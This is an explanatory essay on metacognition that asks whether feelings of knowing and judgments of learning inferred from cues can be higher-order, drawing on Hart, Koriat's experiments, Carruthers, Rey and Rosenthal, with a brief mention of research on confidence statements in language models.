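# Whether a knowledge judgment inferred from cues can be higher-order

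## Knowledge judgments, cues and the meaning of "higher-order"

A knowledge judgment is a judgment of whether one knows something, will remember it later, or has answered a question correctly. A student makes one when she decides that she has learned a chapter, and a witness makes one when she says she is sure she recognizes a face. Psychologists study these judgments as part of metacognition, which they usually define as thinking about thinking, and many of them now believe that people infer the judgments from cues. A cue is a sign that tends to accompany knowledge but is distinct from it, such as a question sounding familiar or an answer coming quickly. If a person judges what she knows by how familiar a question sounds, she may be applying a rule of thumb about questions rather than thinking about her own mind.

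Suppose someone tries to recall the capital of Burkina Faso and fails. She then says that if she saw a list of cities, there would be a 70% chance of her recognizing the right one. (It is Ouagadougou.)

The example is close to laboratory practice. In *Metacognition and Consciousness*, the psychologist Asher Koriat describes a procedure that J. T. Hart introduced in 1965. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. When they fail, they estimate how likely they are to pick the correct answer from among several wrong ones. They later take that multiple-choice test, and the experimenter compares their estimates with the results. Researchers have since run feeling-of-knowing studies with nonsense syllables, the names of entertainers and the capitals of countries (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984).

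The woman in the example has a feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one cannot currently recall. If she had studied a list of African capitals the night before and predicted, for each country, whether she would remember its capital in the morning, those predictions would have been judgments of learning. If she had answered "Ouagadougou" and then given a numerical rating of how likely she was to be right, that rating would have been her confidence in the answer. Koriat notes that feelings of knowing and judgments of learning concern a future memory test, while confidence concerns an answer the person has already given.

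Koriat finds all these judgments "accurate by and large". Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, call human metacognition "only weakly accurate, at best". Both descriptions can be right, since a judgment can beat chance and still often be wrong. But even modest accuracy needs explaining in the Burkina Faso case, because the person cannot produce the answer she is making a judgment about. Hart thought that an internal monitor inspects the memory store directly. On the rival view, which Koriat (2012) describes as gaining popularity, people infer what they know from various beliefs and rules of thumb.

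### What the 70% could be about

The woman's 70% might be about the question. She may think that quiz shows often ask for Burkina Faso's capital and that most people who like geography have come across it. In that case, 70% is her estimate of how easy or well known the item is. She could give the same figure for a stranger with similar interests, and if she is wrong, she is wrong about how widely known the name is.

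The judgment might instead be about the task. In that case, she is predicting that she will probably succeed if she tries to pick the city from the list. The attempt is hers, but it is an event. People often predict whether their own actions will succeed, such as whether they can jump a ditch, and nobody would suppose that they were thinking about their minds.

Or the judgment might be about her own state. She may think, "I have this in memory, but I can't get at it." She is then crediting herself with stored knowledge, and she would be mistaken if the answer were not in her memory, even if she picked the right city by luck.

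The chance that she will pick the right city differs from the chance that she knows the answer. Suppose the list contains four cities, and that she will certainly recognize the capital if her memory holds it and will otherwise guess blindly, with a one in four chance of being right. If *k* is the probability that her memory holds the answer, her chance of success is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives *k* = 0.6, so on these assumptions, someone who is 70% sure of succeeding should be only 60% sure that she knows. With a list of two cities, the same 70% would give a *k* of 0.4. The length of the list affects her chance of success but not what she remembers. Real recognition is more complicated, since people rule out some cities and half-remember others, but the two quantities remain distinct.

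Carruthers and Williams call a state higher-order if it represents, or is about, another state. In their example of comparing two lines, the thought *the left-hand line is longer* is first-order because it concerns the lines, whereas *I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer* is higher-order because it concerns the thinker's uncertainty. By the same standard, "this capital is well known" is first-order, whereas "I know this capital" is plainly higher-order because it is about the thinker's own state.

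The judgment about the task is harder to classify, and researchers classify it differently. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming (2024) separates uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own decision or action. Suppose someone is unsure when Shakespeare was born and spreads her belief over the years from 1550 to 1580. Fleming calls this uncertainty in a world-centered frame of reference. Once she settles on "the 1560s", she can work out how likely that answer is to be correct by adding up the probabilities she gave to the years of that decade. Fleming writes the general quantity as *p*(*a* = *d* | *ŝ*), the probability that the chosen answer *a* matches the true state of affairs *d*, given the person's estimate *ŝ* of the matter in question. He describes this as confidence in a self-centered frame and regards it as the foundation of metacognitive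 judgments.

However, "self-centered" here means about one's own performance, which includes more than what happens in the mind. Alongside the Shakespeare example, Fleming gives a player's confidence that she will score a goal, which is a judgment about where a ball will go. Carruthers and Williams treat a closely related judgment, that a difficult choice will probably turn out badly, as a first-order estimate of risk. Whether "my choice was right" refers to something mental depends on what "my choice" means. It does if the phrase means the act of deciding, but not if it means only the chosen city, so that the judgment is just that this city is the capital of Burkina Faso.

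### Two senses of "metacognition"

Researchers use the word "metacognition" in two ways, so the term does little to settle whether a knowledge judgment inferred from cues can be higher-order. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, traces the ambiguity to the prefix, which can mean *about* ordinary cognition or *above* it. Peter Carruthers makes the same division in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*. In the "above" sense, a process is metacognitive if it monitors or controls other processes, as directing attention and managing the contents of working memory do. In the "about" sense, a process is metacognitive only if it involves thoughts about one's own thoughts. Carruthers calls this metarepresentation, the representation of a representation as such, as when one thinks of oneself as remembering or doubting something.

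The standard framework in psychology fits both meanings of "higher-order". Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into an object level, where learning and retrieval happen, and a meta level, which receives information from the object level (monitoring) and sends instructions back to it (control). A student who notices that a page made no sense and rereads it is doing both. This much describes a hierarchy of control. But Nelson and Narens also held, as Proust (2025) recounts in *Metacognition*, that the meta level contains a model of the object level, and a model of a process is arguably about that process. Carruthers and Williams count Nelson and Narens among those who think metacognition must be about other cognition as well as above it.

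They have good examples of control and monitoring without any such aboutness. Attention controls perception, and nobody calls attention a form of metacognition. Another system monitors sights and memories that a person is not attending to, and draws her attention to one when it matters. It tracks the thing seen or remembered, such as a car drifting into her lane, and the fact that she is *seeing* the car plays no part.

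On Carruthers's account, memory search can work the same way. A person in a memory experiment may report afterwards that she was trying to remember what had been on the screen. That report is a thought about her own mind, but the search need not have involved one. She may simply have asked herself, "What was on the screen?", and acted on whatever came back. In the Burkina Faso case, she would ask, "What is the capital?", which is a question about Africa. She asks about herself only when she asks whether she knows the answer.

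Arguments over animals show what happens when people confuse the two senses. In a common experiment, a monkey has to say which of two lines is longer, or whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. A correct response earns a reward and an error brings a wait, but the monkey can also press a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the discrimination gets harder. The psychologist J. David Smith and his collaborators take this to show that the animals are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers accepts that the monkeys flexibly control their behavior, but denies that the experiments show thoughts about their own uncertainty. He complains that Smith's group treats evidence of the first as evidence of the second. The behavior cannot settle the disagreement because, as Fleming points out, an animal could solve such a task using either its uncertainty about the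 stimulus or its confidence in its own decision, and it is hard to tell which from behavior or neural data alone.

Sometimes the two sides agree on the mechanism. Carruthers proposed, in first-order terms, that a "gatekeeper" holds back action when the options are too evenly matched. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, call the same mechanism metacognitive. Carruthers had also used Anderson and Perlis's work to illustrate confusion about the word "metacognition". They replied in *What puts the “meta” in metacognition?* with their own definition and a different account of what makes a representation about something.

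The dispute is partly about a label, but it also affects what would count as evidence that metacognition came before mindreading, the capacity to attribute beliefs and other attitudes to people. Couchman and colleagues agree with Carruthers that metacognition in a species without mindreading would be dramatic evidence that metacognition came first. If "metacognition" means control, such evidence is easy to find but has little bearing on how creatures came to think about minds. The evidence would matter a great deal, and be much harder to get, if the word means thoughts about thoughts. Proust describes a continuing dispute between "monists", for whom uncertainty counts as metacognitive only when a subject explicitly judges herself uncertain, and "dualists", who also count feelings of uncertainty that involve no such judgment.

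### Route and content

Researchers often assume that answering one of two questions about the woman's 70% figure also answers the other. The first is how she arrived at it, whether by inspecting her memory directly or by inferring the figure from cues. The second is what the figure is about.

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the comparative psychologist Robert Hampton uses two cases to show that people can judge what they know by different routes. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, you would try to retrieve the title and see whether it comes, and nobody else can do this for you. In the second, a friend asks whether you could answer a question that his six-year-old has about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you say yes without searching your memory, because you can infer the answer from your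 training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask. Your friend could have reached the same conclusion about as accurately. Hampton calls the first route private, because it depends on a state that only you can access, and the second public.

The woman with the 70% could have taken either. She may remember that she once studied West African geography, which anyone who knows her could also take into account. Or she may have recalled that the name is a long word beginning with O, which an onlooker wouldn't know unless she mentioned it.

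Whether someone reaches a judgment by inference from cues or by privileged access doesn't determine what the judgment is about. Suppose a friend sees her screw up her face, hears her mutter "it begins with an O", and concludes that she knows the answer. He has no access to her memory and infers this from cues, yet his conclusion is about her mental state. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) studied this possibility experimentally. They had 106 people predict which of their unrecalled answers they would recognize, to find out how far such predictions draw on privileged access and how far on behavior that another person can also observe. The opposite combination is just as ordinary. When she finally remembers "Ouagadougou", she does so through access that nobody else has, but she recalls a fact about a city, not about a mental state.

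So the fact that she inferred her judgment from cues does not show, without a further premise, that it is not about her own mind. The friend's case shows that this premise cannot be that inference never yields conclusions about minds. But his case does not establish that her own 70% is higher-order. He plainly used the idea of her knowing something. The cues alone do not settle whether she used it too, or considered only the fame of the capital or the odds of a successful pick.

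The same question arises for language models, which also state how sure they are, for example by saying "I'm 70% sure". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that people increasingly take advice from these systems and need to know when to rely on it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a stated confidence level comes from an evaluation of the answer or merely from how fluently the model generated it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helps predict when a model will decline to answer, even after controlling for question difficulty. Both 2026 papers use "second-order" for a separate process that evaluates the answer, but such a process could still produce a number that is only about the question or the task.

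## The view that self-knowledge must be direct

The woman who cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso feels that she knows it. We would naturally say this feeling was about her own mind if she could look into her memory and see the answer there. But if she is relying only on how familiar the question sounds, she may seem to be judging the question. This contrast is the main reason to think that a knowledge judgment cannot be higher-order if it is inferred. An early theory of memory and a much older philosophical view of how people know their own minds both support it.

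### Hart's memory monitor

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, measured how accurate feelings of knowing are. Participants tried to recall an answer, judged whether they knew it, and then took a multiple-choice recognition test. Recognizing an answer is usually easier than producing it, so the test can show whether someone's memory held more than she could recall.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. In both, people could predict fairly well whether they would recognize an answer. He called the feeling a "relatively accurate indicator of memory storage" and discussed it in terms of a process that monitors memory. Such a process would be useful because storage and retrieval both fail at times. Someone who can't recall a name but can tell whether it is in her memory can decide whether to keep searching for it or look it up. On this theory, the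 monitor detects that an item is stored even when the person cannot retrieve it.

Nelson and colleagues later measured the accuracy of these feelings in 32 students. The students compared the questions they had failed to answer, judged which answers they were most likely to recognize, and then took a test with four options per question. They picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers measured how well the feelings predicted recognition with a correlation called gamma, which compares questions in pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs in which a student recognized only the answer with the stronger feeling, and *D* the number in which they recognized only the other answer, gamma is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*). The average was 0.29, which means that the stronger feeling went with the recognized answer in about 65% of these pairs, compared with 50%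 by chance.

Modest accuracy doesn't refute Hart's idea of a monitor that reads the memory store, because no test of memory measures only what is stored. As Nelson and colleagues point out, people sometimes choose correctly by eliminating the other options or by luck. They also tried a test without wrong options, in which they flashed the answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could identify it. Stronger feelings of knowing went with earlier identification, but the correlation was weaker still, at 0.16. Better-than-chance accuracy doesn't confirm the monitor either, because a person who used good cues would also beat chance. To separate the two theories, experimenters had to vary the cues independently of what people knew, and Koriat and others later found that feelings of knowing followed the cues.

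Even a working monitor would not by itself make the woman's judgment higher-order. It might detect the stored name and keep the search going without her thinking that she knew it. On Hart's theory, she would have direct access to her memory, but she would still have to form a thought about it.

### Immediacy, authority and privilege

Philosophers came to the view that self-knowledge is direct by thinking about ordinary life. In *Knowing Our Own Minds*, Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000) write that people usually think of self-knowledge as effortless and believe that each of us has a great deal of it. Someone who wants coffee does not have to watch herself walk to the kitchen to know that she wants it. McGlynn (2011) describes the related puzzle of why people's statements about what is on their minds are peculiarly secure compared with their reports on most other matters.

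The traditional view makes three claims about self-knowledge: it is immediate (one does not work it out from evidence), authoritative (other people cannot normally correct it) and privileged (nobody else can get it in the same way). Carruthers's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* reports that Descartes went further and held that knowledge of one's current thoughts is infallible. Few philosophers now agree, but nearly all still believe that people have authoritative and privileged knowledge of some of their judgments, decisions and desires. They disagree about its source. Macdonald's *In My 'Mind's Eye'* (2014) contrasts "detectivists", who appeal to something like inner perception, with "constitutivists", who deny that the security of this knowledge comes from detecting anything.

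On this view, a person who infers what she knows from cues isn't using the direct access that makes self-knowledge special. She is judging herself as she would judge a stranger, and her estimate of 70% starts to look like one that anyone could make.

However, some of the three claims could be true and others false. The philosopher Jordi Fernandez, commenting on Carruthers's essay, observes that a person could often be wrong about her own thoughts and still learn about them in a way that no one else can. Fernandez takes authority to mean that people are more reliable about themselves than about others. Carruthers thinks this is too weak, since nobody would call a person authoritative if she was right about herself 25% of the time and about others 20%.

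Judgments about what one knows are poor candidates for authority, because knowing depends on the facts as well as on the mind, whereas the tradition was chiefly about present thoughts and wishes. Suppose the woman misremembers Bobo-Dioulasso, another city in Burkina Faso, as the capital. She would be right that her memory holds an answer, but anyone with an atlas could show that she doesn't know the capital. If a judgment needed authority to be higher-order, "I know the capital" would not be higher-order however she arrived at it.

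### Rosenthal's condition

The philosopher David Rosenthal gives immediacy a more specific role. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when one has a higher-order thought that one is in it. But some ways of learning about one's own state leave it unconscious. Suppose a man's sister points out that he slams the door after every call from their brother. He accepts the evidence and concludes that he must be angry with his brother, although he does not feel angry. He now has a thought about his anger, but the anger is still not conscious.

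Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, dealt with such cases by stipulating that the higher-order thought must not depend on inference or perceptual input. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, later required only that the person be unaware of any inference behind the thought. Lane and Liang therefore call these higher-order thoughts "seemingly noninferential".

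The condition excludes conscious reasoning about what one knows. If the woman reasons that she must have learned the capital because she once took a course on West Africa, her conclusion does not meet the condition. A feeling of knowing can meet it, even if the feeling comes entirely from cues, because she notices only the feeling. Koriat (2000), in *The feeling of knowing*, argues that such feelings arise from rules of thumb that people apply implicitly and without intending to.

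Rosenthal's condition is about what makes a state conscious, and he needs it only because inferred thoughts can also be about mental states. When the man infers that he is angry, his conclusion is a thought about his anger. If being inferred kept that thought from being higher-order, the condition would have nothing to exclude.

Feelings of knowing still created a difficulty for Rosenthal's theory. Balog (2000), in *Comments on David Rosenthal's ‘‘Consciousness, Content, and Metacognitive Judgments’’*, illustrates it with someone who has the real name of the author of *Out of Africa* on the tip of her tongue. She judges that she knows the name, so she has a higher-order thought about a memory, but the memory is not conscious. Rosenthal answered that she represents the memory only as the state that specifies who the author is, and that to make it conscious she would have to represent its content,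 namely that the author is Karen Blixen.

He also accepted a proposal by Nelson and Narens that people base feelings of knowing on what they can retrieve about the item and on rules for turning it into a judgment, without monitoring unconscious information. Balog notes that there might then be no direct causal link between the stored knowledge and the judgment about it. So he was willing to treat a judgment from cues as a higher-order thought, even though he is the philosopher best known for a non-inferential condition.

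Balog's claim that such judgments are higher-order "on anybody's account" is hasty. She defines metacognitive judgments as judgments about one's mental states, and someone who thinks that the woman's 70% is about the question will deny that it is metacognitive. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, himself separates metacognition from the awareness that makes states conscious. He argues that people can unconsciously monitor states of which they are wholly unaware, as when the solution to a problem they had stopped thinking about suddenly comes to them.

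### Internal tags and daydreams

Georges Rey defends a more modest kind of directness. *We Are Not All 'Self‐Blind'* argues against the view that people learn about their own attitudes by the same sort of inference they make about other people's. Carruthers holds a version of this view, on which people interpret their own behavior, inner speech and imagery. In a 2011 exchange with Carruthers, Rey suggested that the mind attaches tags to some of the representations it produces, much as a computer marks one file as ".doc" and another as ".jpg". On his account, a person would recognize her resentment or doubt from a combination of tags, since he does not expect each everyday category to have its own. Rey's examples are attitudes, but Hart's monitor could work similarly if stored facts carried tags that a person could read without retrieving the facts.

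Rey's main argument concerns people who are lying in bed or daydreaming. He describes a sleepless night with an ache in his leg, an itch in his ear, an advertising jingle, images of Paris and a sudden memory of an altercation with a neighbor. He is confident that he resents what the neighbor said, but the same imagery would fit guilt or shame about his own remarks, or irritation with the city for failing to mark the boundary between their properties. He is doing nothing that an observer could interpret, and the images do not seem to serve any purpose, so his attitude is hard to infer by the usual method of explaining behavior by a person's goals. Rey concludes that if people are reliable about their attitudes at such times, they must have some further evidence, which tags would supply.

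Carruthers replies that there is hardly any evidence of how reliable people are in these cases. People forget most of their daydreams, and a few cases of someone deciding to phone an old friend and then doing so cannot establish much. He adds that people hear fear, doubt and hope in a friend's voice on the telephone, where they also have little to go on besides speech, and could interpret their own inner speech the same way. To explain how Rey tells resentment from guilt, he points to slight changes in the face and posture, and to the possibility that an image has a concept such as *wrong* or *threatening* built into it.

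Rey admits that he knows of no studies of this reliability, so his argument rests on an impression, though many people will share it. Carruthers's account of how one recognizes resentment is also partly conjecture. The daydreaming cases need an explanation, but they do not show that tags are the right one.

Rey and Carruthers also disagree about mistakes. In many experiments, people sincerely report attitudes that they probably do not have. Rey compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people who are concentrating on one thing fail to see another in plain view. Such lapses do not show that people cannot see, and errors about oneself might likewise come from not attending to one's tags. Carruthers objects that this explanation is post hoc, and he compares the tags to fairies that disappear as soon as anyone looks for them. His own theory predicts that the errors should occur when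 the cues would also mislead someone judging another person. Rey answers that misleading cues would distract people from their tags, so he expects the same pattern.

Carruthers has the stronger argument because he can predict which cues will mislead people, whereas Rey has to take that pattern of errors from Carruthers and add that people aren't attending to their tags. But Rey's remark that people may need to be pressed hard before they attend to their tags suggests a test. If misleading cues stopped producing errors once people attended closely to their own attitudes, that would be evidence for tags.

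Rey and Carruthers both take "I resent what she said" to be about an attitude. Rey accepts that nearly all judgments depend on unconscious processes, and he does not claim that people read their tags without inference. He and Carruthers disagree about whether people have special evidence about themselves.

### From "inferred" to "not higher-order"

A judgment about another person's mind can be inferred and still be higher-order. When the friend heard the woman mutter about an O, he inferred that she knew the answer, which is a conclusion about her mind.

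Rey, who defends introspection, gives a counterexample to the view that inference disqualifies judgments about oneself. A woman infers that she has selfish motives from the premise that everyone does. She has no special access to her motives, but her conclusion is still about them. *Memory, imagery, and self-knowledge* discusses another case, from the philosopher Alex Byrne, in which someone looks around, finds a sleeping cat, and infers from this fact about the cat that she *sees* a sleeping cat. The paper disputes that this method could tell her whether she is remembering an event or only imagining it, and recommends a broader kind of inference for that purpose. Her question is about her own state of mind whichever method she uses.

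A defender of directness can reserve the word "introspection" for knowledge that is not inferred, which would exclude cue-based judgments. Whether those judgments are privileged is less clear, since some of the woman's cues, such as the O she recalls, may be available only to her. Either way, the restriction concerns how she knows and does not settle what her judgment is about.

The defender might instead appeal to what the judgment responds to. Hart's monitor would respond to the stored answer itself. If the woman's 70% judgment rises and falls with the familiarity of the question, regardless of what is in her memory, then perhaps it represents only familiarity. But a doctor who infers an infection from a fever is also responding to the fever, and her diagnosis is about the infection. The defender can fairly reply that we know this from the doctor's other thoughts and actions, such as prescribing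 an antibiotic, and can ask for similar evidence that the woman is thinking about her own knowledge.

Fernandez questions how anyone could learn to make such inferences. Suppose a person says to herself that university fees should not go up, and infers that she believes it. She seems to need grounds for thinking that she usually believes what she says to herself, and it is hard to see how she could have checked this without some non-inferential access to her beliefs. Carruthers replies that we learn what other people believe from what they say without first establishing such a correlation. A reliable process of interpretation is enough for knowledge of their beliefs, so it should be enough for knowledge of our own.

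The problem is less severe for memory, because people can check their cues against results. Over the years, the woman may have found that when a question sounds familiar, she usually gets it right once she sees the options. She could learn this without observing her memory directly. But the defender can reply that she may have learned a fact about questions and tests, which she could apply without ever thinking of herself as knowing anything.

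## Koriat: judging one's own memory from cues

Koriat's theory is that people judge what they know by inference, as the woman did when she estimated her chances of answering a question from how familiar it seemed. In his view, people cannot detect whether an answer is in memory or how firmly it is stored. They judge from cues, and their judgments are accurate only to the extent that the cues correlate with what they later remember.

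### Kinds of cue

Koriat set out this "cue-utilization" approach for judgments of learning in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997). In the usual experiment, someone studies a list of word pairs and, after each pair, predicts how likely she is to recall the second word when later shown the first. Koriat sorts the cues she might use into three types: intrinsic, extrinsic and mnemonic.

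Intrinsic cues are features of the material that make it look easy or hard to remember. When Koriat asked 30 people how many out of 100 learners would remember each word pair, their average answers were 99 for *cow–milk* and 22 for *citizen–fox*. Extrinsic cues are the circumstances of learning, such as how often and for how long the learner sees a pair, or whether she forms a mental picture that joins the two words. Mnemonic cues come from her own processing, such as how smoothly she takes in the pair, how quickly the second word comes back to her, or whether she recalled it last time.

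The number of times she has seen a pair can affect her prediction in two ways. She may reason from a belief about memory: "I have seen this three times, so I ought to remember it." Koriat calls such a judgment theory-based, and in later work information-based. Seeing a pair three times also makes it easier to process, and she may feel that she has learned it without thinking about the repetitions. Her judgment is then experience-based. Koriat thinks mnemonic cues generally work through experience, by a rule of thumb that the learner applies without noticing. Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008) liken the division to the one many psychologists draw between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

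### Four experiments on predicting recall

Koriat expected learners to attend to differences between the pairs and give too little weight to the circumstances of learning. If they could instead detect the strength of a memory directly, anything that strengthened it should raise their predictions as much as it raised their recall.

In his first experiment, 32 students studied 50 Hebrew word pairs for five seconds each, gave a prediction from 0% to 100% after each pair, and then took a test on the whole list. Half of them then went through the same list again, and half went through a new one. In the second experiment, 24 students went through a list of 70 pairs four times, and half of them heard a tone whenever they failed to give the right answer. In the third, 24 students saw a single list of 72 pairs, in which some pairs appeared once, some twice and some three times. In the fourth, 30 students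 saw each of those 72 pairs once, for two, four or eight seconds.

| Comparison | Difference in recall (percentage points) | Difference in predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs against hard pairs, first experiment | 29 | 35 |
| Second round against first with the same list, first experiment | 30 | 16 |
| Fourth round against first, second experiment | 40 | 28 |
| Easy pairs against hard pairs, third experiment | 34 | 33 |
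| Easy pairs against hard pairs, fourth experiment | 51 | 42 |
| Eight seconds against two, fourth experiment | 10 | 4 |

The first experiment is the clearest evidence against direct access. Easy material and a second round of study improved recall by almost the same amount, but the students raised their predictions more than twice as much for easy material as for a second round of study. If they had been directly accessing the strength of their memories, they should have raised their predictions about equally for both. The third experiment is also consistent with this, since extra showings within a list helped recall more than the students predicted.

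The results for difficulty are less consistent, since students gave it slightly too much weight in the first experiment and too little in the fourth. A defender of direct access can also point out that people made their predictions right after studying a pair and took the test later, when the memory might have changed. Koriat accepts that predictions need not match test performance perfectly for this reason. But the defender must still explain why the mismatch was so much larger for repetition and study time than for difficulty.

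Practice improved the students' predictions in one respect but made them underestimate their recall more. In the first experiment, those who repeated a list underestimated their recall by about 5 percentage points in the first round and 18 in the second. The tone in the second experiment reduced the general underconfidence. Students recalled 67% on average whether or not they heard the tone, but those who heard it predicted 65% and those who did not predicted 54%. Even the students who heard the tone underestimated how much they improved from round to round.

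Meanwhile, the students got better at predicting which pairs they would remember. The gamma correlation between predictions and recall rose from 0.66 in the first round of the second experiment to 0.89 in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the correlation between predictions and how closely the two words were related fell from 0.93 to 0.73. Koriat concludes that students began with beliefs about which pairs are easy and came to rely more on mnemonic cues. One of these cues was probably the memory of having recalled a pair on the last test, because predictions agreed even more closely with recall on that test than on the next one. More showings or longer study in the third and fourth experiments brought no such gain, and Koriat suspects that repeated testing helped, rather than repeated study.

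He then compared each student's recall with another student's predictions. In the first round, the other student's predictions matched her recall almost as well as her own did, with a gamma of 0.63 against 0.66. By the fourth round, the gamma for her own predictions had risen to 0.89 and the gamma for the other student's had fallen to 0.58. Her early predictions could therefore have been estimates of how memorable the pairs were for anybody, but her later ones were based partly on something the other student lacked, which Koriat describes as "privileged access to personal aspects of encoding and remembering". So he rejects privileged access to the stored memory but accepts that a person may have cues about it that nobody else has.

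### What a failed search leaves behind

In the Burkina Faso case, the woman has already searched her memory and failed. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, traces her feeling of knowing to what the search brought up. He compares Hart's monitor to a computer directory, which lists the files on a disk so the user can check whether a file exists without opening it. On Koriat's "accessibility" account, people have no such directory and find out what they know by trying to retrieve it. Even a failed attempt leaves fragments of the word, associations and memories of when they came across it. The more of this material comes to mind, and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing.

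Koriat does not think people can directly tell whether the material is right. Earlier researchers showed that feelings of knowing rise with the number of correct letters someone recalls, but they forced participants to give a full set of letters and counted only the right ones. Koriat objects that this makes the explanation circular. If people could already tell which letters were correct, they would have the kind of knowledge about their memories that the researchers set out to explain.

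Koriat showed thirty students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students named colors for 18 seconds, then reported as many or as few of the letters as they liked. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for that string if they gave a wrong one. They then rated their chances of identifying the string from among eight options, and took that test.

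The average rating rose from 18% when students reported no letters to 88% when they reported four. Wrong letters raised it too. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, ratings were higher on those with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student confidently gave all four letters of the previous string, none of which were in the current one, and the average rating was 90%.

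Koriat argues that such feelings are predictive because most of what comes to mind is right. In this experiment, 88.8% of the reported letters were correct, so a student who went by the number of letters was mostly going by the number of correct ones. Her feelings were accurate because her memory was accurate, and she did not need a monitor to check it.

To use invented numbers, suppose a friend asks the woman for 100 capitals and she can name only ten. A fragment of a name comes to mind for 50 of the others, and nothing does for the remaining 40. She says she would recognize the capital whenever she has a fragment. Her friend then has her pick each missing capital from a list of four cities. Suppose 45 of the 50 fragments are right, and she picks the correct city in 80% of those cases, or 36. The five wrong fragments mislead her a little, and she gets only one of those capitals. She has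 then recognized 37 of the 50 capitals for which she had a feeling of knowing, or 74%. She guesses at the other 40 and gets ten, or 25%. Her feeling separates the capitals she will recognize from the rest quite well, although she never checks whether a fragment is right.

Now suppose that the friend chooses harder countries, and only five of the 50 fragments are right. She picks correctly in four of those cases and in nine of the 45 where the fragment is wrong. That makes 13 out of 50, or 26%, hardly better than guessing. Her feelings of knowing would be just as strong as before. For Burkina Faso, she might have thought of a name beginning with B, because she half-remembered Bamako, the capital of neighboring Mali. On Koriat's account, the B could have given her the same 70% as the O.

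The claim that correctness makes no difference is slightly too strong. In Koriat's own data, when students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89% if all were right and 82% if some were wrong. He attributes this difference to how easily the letters came to mind. In a second experiment, 24 students memorized strings of five letters, and Koriat timed how quickly they began to answer. Students tended to start sooner when their reports were accurate, and for the same number of letters, they gave higher ratings after a quick start (43%) than after a slow one (39%). A person can therefore get some information about correctness from speed, which is itself a cue.

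Koriat also tested whether the feelings contained any information that the letters did not. He predicted that students would recognize a string if they had reported three or more letters, and was right 72% of the time. Predictions from the students' own feelings, divided at each student's median, were right 61% of the time. This comparison favors the letters unfairly, because a median split treats about half of a student's feelings as negative even if she recognized nearly everything. Across the full range of ratings, recognition correlated about equally with the number of letters (0.33 on average) and with the feelings (0.34). In the experiment with five letters, the number of letters predicted recognition better.

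An onlooker who knew how many letters a student had recalled could therefore have predicted her recognition about as well as she could, while one who only watched her would have done worse. Koriat reports that when Nelson and Narens had observers judge from people's faces and how long they took, the observers did better than chance but worse than the people themselves. He thinks the observers lacked the clues that had come to the other person's mind.

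These findings are correlational, and remembering FKDR for 18 seconds is unlike trying to recall a capital learned years ago. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) therefore used general-knowledge questions and sorted them by how readily they brought an answer to mind, right or wrong. People had stronger feelings of knowing for questions that readily brought answers to mind, regardless of whether they later recognized the correct answer.

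### Familiar questions and illusions of knowing

Other psychologists have proposed that feelings of knowing depend on how familiar the question is, rather than on what comes to mind about the answer. In experiments supporting this cue-familiarity account, seeing some words from a question in advance made people more likely to feel that they knew the answer, but did not help them remember it. Seeing the answer in advance generally did not strengthen the feeling.

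Koriat has suggested that the two accounts may overlap, because a question could seem familiar precisely when it brings many associations to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts early and that the accessibility of information matters later, but only if the question was familiar enough to set off a search. The name "Burkina Faso" might first give the woman a sense that she could answer, and recalling the letter O might then strengthen it. If she had never heard of the country, she would probably have given up before any letter came to her.

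Both cues can produce illusions of knowing, in which people feel they know something they don't. Koriat (2000) describes an extreme result from the general-knowledge research, in which the more convinced people were that they knew an answer, the less likely they were to know it. He regards such reversals as exceptions because the cues usually have some validity. In *Metamemory*, Koriat (1998) warns that such illusions can still have troubling consequences because people generally trust these feelings.

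Illusions do not prove that direct access never happens. In *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, their reply to commentators, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000) concede that they cannot imagine an experiment that would reject direct access outright. They reasonably prefer their own theory because it explains the results without direct access, and because saying that people "just know" what they know leaves the original question unanswered.

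### Why Koriat calls the judgments metacognitive

Koriat treats these judgments as judgments about one's own knowledge, even though people reach them by inference. In 2000, he defined metacognitive monitoring as the subjective assessment of what one knows, which doesn't specify how one makes the assessment. A person may rely on cues such as the speed of an answer or the sound of a question, but she uses them to estimate whether the answer is in her memory.

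Koriat and Levy-Sadot compare having a feeling of knowing with seeing depth. On a view that goes back to Helmholtz, the visual system unconsciously infers distance from cues, and the person sees that one thing is farther away than another without seeming to see the cues. If the comparison holds, a feeling of knowing could be about knowledge in the way that a visual experience is about distance, even though neither comes from direct contact with what it is about.

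Koriat also argues that an unconscious inference produces a conscious feeling, which can then guide deliberate action. People search longer for answers they feel they know. In research with Morris Goldsmith, he had students answer every question on a test and rate their confidence, then choose which answers to volunteer, with a reward for accuracy. The gamma correlation between confidence in an answer and the decision to volunteer it was 0.97 when students had to recall the answers and 0.93 when they chose from options.

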